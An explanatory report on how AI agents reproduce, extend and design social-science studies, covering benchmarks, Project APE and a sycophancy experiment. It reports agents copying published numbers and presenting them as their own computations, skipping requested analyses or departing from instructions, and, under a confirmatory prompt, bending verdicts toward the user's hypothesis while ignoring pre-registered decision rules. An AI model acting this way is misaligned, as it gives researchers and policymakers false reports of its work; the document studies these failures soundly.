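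These scores come from packages that a person had already got working. In ordinary archives, the main obstacle is missing material. In *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), a workflow built by Yiqing Xu of Stanford and Leo Yang reproduced 87% of 92 studies from start to finish. The rest failed because their packages were incomplete. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) reports that once agents had located the right data and code, the code produced the exact published value in 279 of 301 cases. Human teams do about as well. In the 110-paper effort reported in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science*, researchers reproduced more than 85% of the published claims, all from journals that required authors to share data and code.

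Agents are also cheap. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used agents to reproduce ten management papers and test how far each result depended on the original authors' choices. The median cost was $56 a paper, for about three hours of agent time.

### Rebuilding an analysis without the code

In principle, an article describes its methods well enough for another researcher to redo the analysis. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) tested this on 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced using the original code. One model read each paper and described its methods without the results. An agent then received that description, the data, and copies of the tables with every number removed, and had to write new code to fill in the numbers. The researchers removed the numbers because, in early trials, agents that could see the results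 often copied them.

Kohler and colleagues tried seven combinations of model and agent software. The best, GPT-5.4 in an open-source program called OpenCode, got the sign of a coefficient right 91% of the time, and the worst did so 75% of the time. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. These figures leave out coefficients that the agent failed to produce, about one in seven for the best combination.

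More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients also fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones, but this is a generous margin. In the mail-voting study, the estimated Democratic gain was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3, in the model that allowed most flexibly for county trends. Anything from about 0.1 to 1.3 points would count as a match, although a gain of 1.3 points would matter far more to a party than a gain of 0.1. Kohler and colleagues also gave each number a grade, with an A for anything within 2% of the original and a B for anything within 20%. Even the best agents averaged an A on only about a quarter of the tables, and an A or a B on about 60%.

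The most common reason for a mismatch was that the article didn't fully describe what its code did. One paper's data coded the Democrats as 200, but the article never mentioned this. One agent assumed the code was 100 and got the table wrong, while another assumed 200 and came close. Kohler and colleagues used a model to trace the causes of mismatches, and people audited a sample of its work. The auditors agreed that 49 of 53 mismatches were meaningful, but confirmed the stated cause in only 33 of 49 cases, so the ranking of causes is tentative.

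The same agent may also get different results each time it runs. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers. The grades for whole tables were fairly stable, but in between a quarter and a third of the comparisons between runs, a coefficient differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. A single failed attempt to reproduce a paper is therefore poor evidence against it.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo et al., 2026) also found, in a larger sample, that AI reproduced a study's conclusion more often than its exact numbers. For each of 180 studies, Claude Opus 4.7 received the paper, its central claim and a dataset, then wrote and ran its own analysis five times. In the 169 studies that yielded a usable estimate, the model reached the original conclusion 80% of the time. It came within 0.05 standard deviations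 of the original effect size only 24% of the time, and within 0.2 half the time. For some studies the original data were unavailable and the model used data from a later replication, which lowered its agreement with the original results.

Human analysts had reanalysed 82 of these studies. On this subset, the model agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time and the humans 83% of the time. This doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because if some of the published results are wrong, an independent checker should disagree with them. The humans could choose any analysis they could defend, while the model worked from a paper that contained the expected answer. The model's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the published ones and only 0.11 with those of the human analysts.

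Holtdirk and colleagues also removed the methods sections from the papers, and the rate of close matches stayed at 24%. It fell to 22% when the model had only the abstract. Perhaps the methods sections omit details needed to reproduce the exact number, as Kohler and colleagues found, or perhaps the model made little use of those sections and ran the usual analysis for that kind of question.

### Judging whether a paper reproduces

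Hu and colleagues built REPRO-Bench to test directly how well agents judge whether a paper's findings can be reproduced. It has 112 papers, each with a public report by people who had tried to reproduce it. An agent receives the article, the replication package and a list of the main findings, and gives the paper a score from 1 to 4. A score of 1 means major findings can't be reproduced, 2 means the code has minor errors or inconsistencies, 3 means the only problems are in reporting, and 4 means everything reproduces. One paper with a score of 3 had rounded 3.848 first to 3.85 and then to 3.9.

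The best of three existing agents gave the right score for 21.4% of the 112 papers; random guessing would get 25%. An agent that Hu and colleagues designed got 36.6% right. Because 48 of the papers have a score of 4, which means fully reproducible, a program that gave every paper a 4 would have got 43% right, more than any of the agents.

The AI of that period didn't improve results when people worked with it, either. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) found that human-only teams had a success rate 57 percentage points higher than AI-led teams. In the published version of the experiment, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), researchers with AI help did no better than researchers without it.

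Agents have improved greatly since then, but the ten impossible tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench suggest that their verdicts are still fragile. Given only the data and code, Claude Code and Codex both correctly reported every time that the task couldn't be done. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave them the article, Claude Code was right only 63.3% of the time and Codex 90%. In the other cases, the agents tended to copy the expected number from the article and report it as if they had computed it.

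Alizadeh and colleagues then tried a confirmatory prompt, an instruction that indicates the desired conclusion. They asked the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose results that "most closely align" with those in the article. On the impossible tasks, Codex's score fell from 90% to 60%. Claude Code scored 70%, slightly higher than when it had the article without the prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues describe both agents as giving way to the prompt, but they compare Claude Code's 70% with its perfect score without the article. Its drop seems to have come from seeing the published results rather than from the prompt.

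On the full set of tasks, Codex's accuracy was 62.1% with only the data and code, and 65.4% when it also had the article. Adding the prompt raised accuracy to 74.1% and reduced the share of tasks Codex gave up on from 12.2% to 0.5%. Persistence is useful when a task has an answer, but it may also lead an agent to invent one when there is none.

A hypothetical example shows what this would mean for a journal that used Codex as a checker. Let p be the share of papers that really reproduce, s the share of those that the agent passes, and f the share of irreproducible papers that it passes by mistake. The proportion of all "reproduces" verdicts that are false is then

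(1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The results below are calculated from Codex's test scores. They assume that 80 of every 100 papers reproduce, which is somewhat below what human teams found in economics and political science, and that Codex passes a paper whenever it produces a number that matches the article.

| For 100 papers | Article only | Article and confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible papers passed (of 80) | 52 | 59 |
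| Irreproducible papers passed (of 20) | 2 | 8 |
| Share of "reproduces" verdicts that are false | about 4% | about 12% |

The prompt makes the agent look better because the agent then passes more of the papers that deserve to pass. But the share of its passes that are false reassurances rises from one in 27 to about one in eight. These figures assume that 80 papers in 100 reproduce. If 95 did, the shares would be about 1% and 3%.

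The accuracy figures for the reproducible papers include the ten impossible tasks, but excluding those tasks changes the figures by only about a point. A bigger weakness is that the estimate of f rests on just ten tasks, each tried three times. All ten also involve missing material, and an agent might do better or worse on a paper whose code runs but gives a different number from the published one. When Holtdirk and colleagues tried supportive and sceptical instructions on Opus 4.7, the rate of close matches differed by only four points.

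### A check of 4,452 economics packages

For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) downloaded every replication package they could find for articles published since 2000 in the top five general economics journals, 4,452 in all. Their language model workflow reruns the calculations and flags a discrepancy when something doesn't agree with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

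The figure doesn't show that most of the best-regarded work in economics is wrong. The abstract and introduction give no minimum size for a discrepancy, so a difference in the third decimal place and a reversed conclusion might both count. They also don't give the number of flags that people confirmed, and some flags may be mistakes by the model.

Counting by article also makes the total look worse, because each article contains so many numbers. The papers that Kohler and colleagues used had an average of 296 numbers in their tables. If a checker finds a mismatch in only one number in 200, and mismatches are independent, the chance that a paper with 296 numbers gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.995²⁹⁶, or 77%. So a 78% rate of flagged articles is compatible with nearly every published number being right, but also with far more of them being wrong. People have to go through the flags to find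 out which is true.

A smaller exercise suggests what they might find. *The Economist*, quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, worked with Refine, a firm that uses AI to check research, on 100 papers that the top five economics journals accepted in 2026. Several models flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 a paper. A human reviewer then checked the papers for serious errors and found that one paper in ten had at least one. Refine looked for problems of interpretation as well as failed calculations, so its flags differ from those of Schwartz and colleagues. Still, if the two sets of flags are at all alike, most of the 3,460 articles have only minor problems, and a few hundred have serious ones.

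The counts are provisional. Schwartz and colleagues change the workflow as they learn from individual cases, and the work on appendices is less complete than the work on articles. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.

They also tested how much the findings depend on small parts of the data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Percentages exaggerate changes in small numbers. An estimate that moves from 0.1 to 0.25 points has changed by 150%, though a reader might reasonably regard both as about zero. Still, a result that depends on one unit deserves a closer look, and an agent can now flag such results at little cost.

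Some of the workflow's other output is easier to trust because a computer can check it. In 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy, which anyone can confirm by running both versions. It also proposed extensions to 923 articles, but economists have to judge whether these are worthwhile.

Automatic checkers are becoming much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured recall, the share of known errors that a checker detects, in studies of public policy. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July a version of Codex found 99% on a test with a single error to find. But recall doesn't measure false alarms. A checker that flagged every line would have 100% recall and be useless. For a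 journal deciding which authors to question, the proportion of flags that are correct matters at least as much.

### Testing a claim on new data

Replicating a study requires finding or collecting new data before running the analysis. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) used 39 claims that human teams had already tested on new data. Twenty had held up, meaning the new data showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and 19 had not. Given the paper and the claim, an agent had to extract details of the study's data, methods and results, search the web for suitable new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim held up.

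The agents were bad at finding replication data. GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's sources for 12 of the 19 studies whose data were on the web, and all the sources for only three. Nguyen and colleagues gave the agents the right data for the later stages, so that a failed search wouldn't affect those results. GPT-5 then agreed with the human verdict on 30 of the 39 claims, and the other three models agreed on 19 to 26. Answering "it held up" every time would have matched the human verdict on 20.

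GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and current agents may search much better. They may also find a suitable dataset that the human team didn't use, which would count as a failure in this test. But about half of the 39 studies were experiments, and repeating an experiment means recruiting new participants, which web searching can't replace. Finding new data is much easier in fields with large shared databases. Schwartz and colleagues describe work by Muravyev, who used a language model to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles and re-estimate 1,005 of them on data from after the original study ended.

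The mail-voting study shows what extending a published result involves. Andy Hall, a Stanford political economist who co-wrote the study, described the process in the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science*. Claude first read the article and its replication files and drew up a plan, which Claude Code then carried out. The agent translated the analysis into Python and reproduced the original estimates, matching all twelve coefficients in the main tables. It then collected data on elections up to 2024, re-estimated the effects and drafted a paper. In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, Hall puts the total time at under an hour, compared with several months for the original.

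Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then rebuilt the extension by hand. Claude had correctly recorded when 29 of 30 California counties joined the state programme. It dated Imperial County a year too early, as Straus did at first, because the official website was unclear. The election results that both had collected were almost identical. Claude's main omission was the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, which did little harm because every county in those states had already switched. Claude also lost some observations because it calculated turnout from votes for president instead of using the original definition.

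These mistakes barely changed the main results. Claude estimated that universal mail voting raised turnout by 2.6 percentage points, and Straus estimated 2.3. For the Democratic vote share, in the model with the most flexible county trends, Claude's estimate was 0.3 and Straus's was 0.4. Straus and Hall conclude that a person might also have made the kind of errors Claude made in this part.

They were much less impressed with the analyses that had no published model to follow. Claude dropped the county trends from these, although the trends had made a large difference to the original findings. One robustness check left out the 2024 election, although the instructions were to leave out 2020. In another, the paper's text described a comparison among counties that eventually switched, but the code explicitly included counties that never did.

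Claude also skipped a comparison that Hall had requested, between the effect up to 2018 and the effect afterwards. Straus ran it, and in the version with a straight-line trend for each county, the estimated rise in turnout was 2.3 points in the earlier period and only about 0.1 in the later one. A reader of Claude's paper would have seen a steady gain of around two points and had no reason to suspect that it might have disappeared.

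### Exact reproductions of wrong results

Rerunning a study's code can reproduce the published results without revealing errors in how the code handles the data. Hu and colleagues describe a study that recorded race with a variable for colour. The code gave the value zero both to people listed as white and to people listed as "other". Anyone who reran it would have obtained the published numbers, but when the reproducers corrected the mistake, the main findings changed significantly. In the project that reproduced more than 85% of claims, a quarter of the papers contained coding errors, excluding trivial problems such as a wrong file path.

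Even code without mistakes may carry out a method that gives the wrong answer. The equation in the mail-voting study estimates one average effect from counties that switched at different times, partly by comparing counties that have just switched with counties that switched earlier. Suppose the policy raises turnout by two percentage points at the first election after a county switches and by four from the second onwards. County A switches first. When county B switches at the next election, its turnout rises by two points, but so does A's, because the effect there grows from two to four. The comparison gives zero, even though the policy worked in both counties. Statisticians have developed estimators that avoid such comparisons, and the study of business research reproduced the printed values as a first step towards checking whether the new estimators change them.

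The problem with Claude's extension of the mail-voting study is what its variables measure. Rerunning the code on the same data will again show that turnout rose by 2.6 points. But Claude coded California's counties by programme membership, so from 2020 its analysis compares counties that mailed everyone a ballot with other counties that did the same. That may be why Straus found almost no effect after 2018. Straus noticed the problem because California had changed its law, and rerunning the code would not have revealed that change.

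## Can AI choose and design new studies worth doing?

When Claude extended the mail-voting study, Hall had already chosen the question, and the original study provided a way to answer it. A researcher starting a new study has to find a question whose answer would matter, and then a research design, which is a plan for separating the cause of interest from other explanations. Methodologists broadly agree on what makes a design credible, such as a comparison group that would have followed the same trend without that cause, but they have no similar standard for whether a question matters.

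### Models against a leading political scientist

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tests both skills with a benchmark called SnyderBench. Hall and Myers asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from the old GPT-3.5 to Anthropic's recent Fable 5.2, to propose causal studies of American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important question with a design that could credibly answer it. As examples of good work, they gave the models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who was Hall's adviser and often writes with him. Each model made 15 proposals, and more than 260 of the 285 were usable.

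Graders then compared proposals in pairs, one written by a model and one condensed from a highly cited paper of Snyder's, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models, and others were PhD candidates in American politics whom Hall and Myers deliberately chose for not knowing Snyder's work well. For the grade Hall and Myers call identification, graders first said which design would more convincingly answer its own question. For contribution, they then said which proposal would teach us more about something important in American politics, assuming that nobody yet knew the answers.

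GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's in only 9% of comparisons, and almost every model released before 2026 did worse than he did. The early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, so other differences between the states could explain the result. Almost every new frontier model from January 2026 onward did better than Snyder. These models look for natural experiments, in which some rule or accident has sorted similar people or places into groups almost at random. Human and LLM graders both preferred the newer designs.

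On contribution, even the newest models mostly lost. Graders found their questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

Models have also become better at designing experiments in AI research. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed problem and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a human expert's score. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the experts. On this measure, frontier models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The trend in the models' final scores, however, shows no such break. The sudden change in SnyderBench may also be partly due to how Hall and Myers measured it, since a modest improvement can turn many narrow losses into narrow wins.

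### Old papers, short summaries and 22 examples

Snyder published many of these papers decades ago, and political scientists now expect much stronger causal designs than they did then. The newest models have learned from the later literature, so when one of them beats a Snyder paper on design, the result may reflect changes in the field's standards more than an advantage over Snyder. Asking graders to assume that the answers are unknown removes hindsight about findings, but not about methods. It also means that graders don't mark a model down for proposing a study that somebody has already published.

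The condensed versions also make it hard for a grader to tell whether the data for a proposed study exist. Snyder's summaries describe studies that he carried out with existing data, but a model can propose a study that nobody has to carry out. It might, for example, propose to study mail voting in a state that chose by lottery which counties would switch first. That would be a better design than the one Thompson and colleagues used, if such a lottery had ever been held.

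The 22 examples probably raised the models' grades on design, because the models could copy Snyder's kind of reasoning. They may have lowered the grades on contribution, because a variation on one of Snyder's themes looks derivative beside the original. Running the same models without the examples would show how much each grade depends on them.

The comparison also favours Snyder because Hall and Myers chose his highly cited papers but didn't select among the models' proposals. Suppose that a model and Snyder have equally good ideas on average, and that his highly cited papers are the best tenth of his. A randomly chosen idea from the model would then beat one of those papers only 5% of the time. This makes the newer models' success on design more impressive, and their losses on contribution don't show that their questions are worse than a good political scientist's ordinary ones. Hall and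 Myers say they would love to test the models against ideas that Snyder hasn't yet published, which would deal with the age of the papers and most of the selection.

### Can anyone say which question is better?

Hall and Myers interpret the contribution grades in two ways. Models may be unable to recognise what makes political research important, though they might still learn to. Or the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in a field like this, in which case there is nothing for models to learn. The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, which supports the second interpretation.

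But if graders had chosen at random, the models would have won about half the time. Unless the LLM graders account for most of the gap, the human graders must have shared some preference for Snyder's questions. They could still have disagreed often. Suppose each grader has a 60% chance of preferring Snyder's question in any pair, whatever the two questions are. The models will lose 60% of the comparisons, but two graders will agree on only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The graders would share a mild preference for Snyder's kind of question but have no common view about any particular pair. Training a model on their choices could teach it to sound more like Snyder, but not to tell a good question from a bad one.

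Borrowing an idea from the economist Alex Imas, Hall and Myers also wonder whether a question's quality is a "relational good", meaning something people value because a human made it. This can't directly explain the grades, since the graders didn't know which proposals humans had written, although some may have guessed from the prose. It seems more plausible as an explanation of what happens after publication. A question becomes important partly because other researchers take it up, and they may be more willing to take up a respected colleague's question than a model's.

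With help, people can agree more than they did in SnyderBench. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Discussing the proposals and dropping weakly held judgments together raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%. In the final set of 92 pairs of proposals, estimated agreement was 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs. This supports the first reading, because there was something to learn and the models hadn't fully learned it. However, high agreement on the easier cases that remained is no evidence that the hard cases have a right answer.

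Using citation counts would avoid the need for graders. *TastyBench* uses the speed at which papers gather citations as a proxy for research taste, but describes the measure as flawed. Citation speed, like journal placement, can reward a famous author or a fashionable topic.

Both readings are probably partly right. Experts can recognise trivial questions and agree to reject them, and models may still propose too many. Among the remaining questions, there may often be no fact about which is better, only different views about what political science is for.

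### From a policy question to a finished paper

SnyderBench covers only the proposal stage. In Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), which the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott leads at the University of Zurich, AI agents carry out their own studies. Governments adopt huge numbers of policies that nobody rigorously evaluates, and the project aims to automate the evaluations.

Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes the procedure. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, proposes policy questions, and other models help rank them. The agent then looks for public data that could answer the chosen question. If the data isn't available, it is supposed to move to another question rather than make anything up. According to SourcePulse's *ape-papers*, the agent files a timestamped research plan before starting the analysis. It writes and runs the code, drafts the paper and sends it to other models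 for review. Some reviewers check any theoretical model in the paper, the tables and figures, or the prose, while others write reports like a journal referee's. Claude Code then revises the paper in response. Eleven outside models from seven companies take part, so that no model evaluates its own work.

The finished papers compete in a tournament against recent articles from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The judge, Google's small model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares two papers at a time and picks the better one based on research design, novelty, policy relevance, execution and scope. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that the judge isn't told which paper an AI wrote. It also compares each pair in both orders, because the order often affects an LLM judge's choice. A rating system called TrueSkill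 turns the results into an estimate of each paper's quality, with a margin of uncertainty. Beating a highly rated paper raises the estimate more than beating a weak one. Papers that fail checks for fabricated data or can't be reproduced receive extra losses.

The published papers win 82.9% of their matches with AI papers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compares 912 AI papers from APE with 41 published ones to test whether ideas or execution explain the gap. To compare ideas, Li had a model condense each paper's question and design into about 130 words. Two other models, trained on where past papers had appeared, then estimated the chance that each idea was good enough for a top journal. The average was 47.1% for the published papers and 16.5% for the AI papers. To compare execution, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored the full papers against a rubric. The published papers averaged 4.38 out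 of 5, and the AI papers averaged 3.84.

To compare the two gaps, Li divided each by the typical spread of scores, which gives 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li attributes 71% of the overall difference to ideas, which equals 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90). Only seven AI papers beat the median published paper on both ideas and execution.

The models were trained on journal placement, so it isn't surprising that they favoured papers from leading journals, and part of the idea gap may reflect what editors like. This comparison can't show whether the AI papers have worse ideas than the average published paper. The economist Scott Cunningham argues in *Claude Code 29* that the test that matters is whether AI papers can get past the editors of ordinary field journals, since most economists publish there.

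Li found that the AI papers rely heavily on one method, a sign of narrowness that doesn't depend on any grader's taste. Difference-in-differences, which the mail-voting study used, is the main design in 74% of the AI papers but only 24% of the published ones. It suits the policy changes the agents search for, which some places adopted and others didn't. Questions that need a field experiment or newly collected data will rarely come up, however important they are.

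### Errors in the first 1,000 papers

The tournament judge reads papers, and a paper can read well even if its numbers are wrong. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott say that until recently they didn't know how good the project's papers were, because having people check them all would have cost too much. They have now run an AI checker over the 1,000 papers the agents wrote between January and April 2026. According to *The Economist*, as quoted by Cowen, every paper had at least one error, and 842 had a severe one. Some of these severe errors invalidated the main result.

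In Refine's check of top-journal papers, the human reviewer found a serious error in one in ten. The two exercises used different checkers and possibly different standards, and some of the 842 are probably false alarms. But Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that AI checkers miss more when a paper contains several errors, so some severe ones may have gone unnoticed. Even if half of the 842 papers had no severe errors, 42% of the AI papers would still have one, about four times the share among the top-journal papers.

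These results cast doubt on the tournament. The AI papers won about 17% of their matches against published papers. If every AI paper played equally often, and the 158 without a severe error won every match, their wins would make up only about 16% of the matches. So unless the checker is badly wrong, the judge sometimes preferred a paper with a severe error to one in a leading journal, and probably did so often.

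They also cast doubt on Li's conclusion that ideas are the main problem. Gemini gave the AI papers respectable marks for execution and found no significant difference from published papers on robustness checks. But it marked only the finished text, where an error in the code may not be visible. If 84% of AI papers and 10% of published papers have a severe error, the gap in execution is much larger than the rubric scores suggest. Ideas could still be a weakness. In another study, an AI referee found that APE papers did better in crowded fields, where there is more existing work to draw on.

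The severe errors also matter for interpreting SnyderBench, where designs by models from the same period looked better than Snyder's on paper. The agents behind the APE papers had to find data and make their designs work, and most failed somewhere. Those agents used Opus 4.6, and current models may do much better. Checkers that catch more errors should also help, because agents can then correct them before publication. For now, *Project APE* carries a warning not to base policy on its papers.

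### Do the agents report selectively?

A study can mislead without containing any mistakes. If a researcher tries many analyses and reports only the statistically significant ones, a practice called p-hacking, readers can mistake a chance result for a real effect. Suppose a policy has no effect and a researcher runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Running 20 analyses used to take work, but an AI agent can do it in minutes.

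Cunningham studied 651 of the APE papers in a post titled *Do AI Agents Writing Full Manuscripts at the Social Catalyst Lab P-Hack?*. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, he used Claude Code to extract the papers and sent them all to an OpenAI model for analysis. His main question was about rhetoric, specifically how the agents think people expect researchers to present such findings. In a later post, in Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape Library*, he describes the agents as cautious writers who "are honest with what they find". He also observes that they rely heavily on difference-in-differences, often with one of the newer estimators.

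This is mildly reassuring, because an agent that reports finding nothing hasn't p-hacked a discovery, at least in that paper. But a cautious tone is weak evidence about analyses the paper leaves out, and a model can learn that tone from published articles that report results selectively.

There are better ways to check. If researchers keep trying until a result passes the threshold for significance, a large set of papers will have too many results just past the threshold and too few just short of it. With hundreds of papers from the same system, this pattern should be easy to see. The timestamped plans allow a more direct check, because anyone can compare the analysis an agent planned with the one it reported. This works only if the plans specify details such as the outcome, the comparison group and the equation, since a plan to "estimate the effect on voting" permits almost any analysis.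 The project also publishes its failures, so disappointing results shouldn't disappear, as they often do when researchers can't get them into a journal.

### When analysis becomes cheap

If agents can do the analysis but are less good at choosing questions, people could choose the questions. *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (Wallsten, 2026) describes a study of six broadband subsidy programmes in which Wallsten chose the questions, designs and comparison groups, and Claude assembled the data, ran the analysis and drafted text. The work took about two weeks, whereas Wallsten would once have needed a year and a research assistant. OpenAI's Codex then wrote its own code to re-estimate the results and matched 561 of the 563 numbers in the tables; the other two were rounding errors.

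The economist Jason Furman gave AI much more of the work. His *AI-Generated Economics Papers* describes a system that takes a topic, often just one line, and has Claude find a question and produce the whole paper. One of the papers examines whether new data centres raise electricity prices, and finds no detectable change for households in the six years after a county gets its first one. Many people would like that question answered, but most of the reason it matters comes from the topic, which a person chose. Furman warns that nobody has verified the papers.

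Cunningham worries that researchers will study trivial questions now that analysis takes almost no effort. His own demonstration, a paper on marijuana legalisation and the labour market, took about three and a half hours, and he watched Netflix for most of that time. When a study took a year, its author had a strong reason to ask first whether it was worth doing.

The best evidence on how researchers respond to coding agents comes from a randomized trial, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it was studying its own product, and it donated the accounts, according to MIT's recruitment notice. In March 2026 the trial's researchers recruited social scientists who weren't yet using coding agents, randomly chose 400 of them to receive two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group for six months. Those given Claude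 Code started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so more papers may appear later, but researchers may also abandon the extra projects. The offer of Claude Code changed habits only moderately, as 42% of the group offered it used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on someone who fully adopts an agent could therefore be larger than 14%.

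Anthropic also found that researchers who chose to use coding agents produced more research than those who didn't, and that an LLM grader rated their work more highly. This is much weaker evidence, because the early adopters already differed from other researchers. In *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), the company's survey before the trial, researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use the tools. The randomized comparison avoids that problem, but a count of new projects doesn't show how many were worth starting.

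## Do AI analysts bend their conclusions to suit the user?

A language model is sycophantic when it gives the answer a user seems to want even though the evidence doesn't support it. An AI analyst could do this even if all its numbers were correct, by choosing methods that favour the user's view or describing mixed results as support for it. Human researchers can do both too, so how often they do is the natural baseline for judging AI analysts.

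### One dataset, 73 research teams

In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 research teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Every team had the same international survey, which asks people whether government should be responsible for things like jobs, health care and housing. The teams' estimates ranged from a strong reduction in support to a strong increase. Only eight teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The share of a team's own tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions.

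The teams could reasonably measure immigration by its stock (how many immigrants live in a country) or its flow (how many arrive), include more or fewer countries, and analyse each survey question separately or combine them into a scale. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) re-analysed the study and found that researchers' prior views predicted these choices. Teams opposed to immigration tended to use the stock measure with fewer countries and a single survey question, while teams that favoured immigration more often used flows with more countries, or the combined scale.

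The effect on the results seems small. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) divides the teams into thirds by their attitudes to immigration policy. The most opposed third had an average estimate of −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for the middle third, and two teams in each group declared the hypothesis supported. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) even cites the original study as evidence that analysts' prior beliefs were not strongly associated with their results. The teams also chose their own methods, so a team's training might explain both its politics and its preferred statistical model.

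### The same task for Claude Code and Codex

Alizadeh and colleagues gave this task to Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times each. The agents received the data but no analysis code. In each run, the agent had to write a research plan before analysing anything, carry out the plan, and choose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support, or not testable.

Alizadeh and colleagues divide a study into two layers. The design layer consists of choices of method, such as which countries to include. The verdict layer turns the resulting estimates into a claim about the hypothesis. Varying the design is useful because it shows whether a result depends on one particular method. But giving an analyst freedom over the verdict is dangerous, because they can look at the estimates before deciding what counts as support for the hypothesis.

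The table compares the agents with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Significantly negative | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Not significant | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significantly positive | 19% | 4% | 16% |
| Typical overlap in method between two models from the same group | 45% | 45% | 70% |

The agents didn't converge on one method, although some researchers had worried that AI would push everyone towards the same one. None of the agents' statistical models matched a human one on all 174 recorded choices. But the number of estimates is a poor measure of variety. Codex produced about as many estimates as the human teams, yet its models were much more alike. Both agents rarely included Eastern European countries, while a quarter of the human teams did, so a result that holds across 50 of the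 agents' analyses may not hold in a wider set of countries.

With a neutral prompt, the agents' verdicts were close to the human ones. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in two of 20 runs (10%) and Codex in three of 20 (15%), compared with 11% of the human teams.

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and who favoured tougher immigration laws. This changed some of the agents' methods, but the changes did not match the differences between human teams with different prior views. For both agents, the average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Claude Code found support for the claim about immigration in five runs and Codex in four. Both counts were higher than without the instruction, but chance could easily produce such increases.

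### From 10% support to 90%

A confirmatory prompt to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis had a much larger effect. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, and Codex in five, up from three. The same kind of prompt had made Codex worse at recognising impossible reproductions.

Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its verdicts. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, which could be chance, and about three-quarters still didn't significantly support the hypothesis. Codex's share of significantly negative estimates rose by about one percentage point, but its share of significantly positive ones, which count against the hypothesis, fell from 16% to 5%. Alizadeh and colleagues take that fall as a sign that the prompt didn't steer Codex's methods, but having fewer contrary results also helps the hypothesis.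 With 20 runs, it is hard to rule out a modest effect on either agent's estimates.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance what will count as support, such as a significantly negative effect on at least four of the six survey questions. Of Claude Code's 20 plans, 11 contained such a rule under the neutral prompt and 8 did under the confirmatory prompt.

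Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule ended in support, but at least six of the eight confirmatory runs with a rule did. Six neutral plans had a demanding rule of the four-out-of-six kind, compared with two confirmatory plans. The agent also quoted a rule from its plan in ten of the neutral conclusions but only two of the confirmatory ones. Putting a rule in the plan gives little protection if the same agent can ignore it when writing the conclusion.

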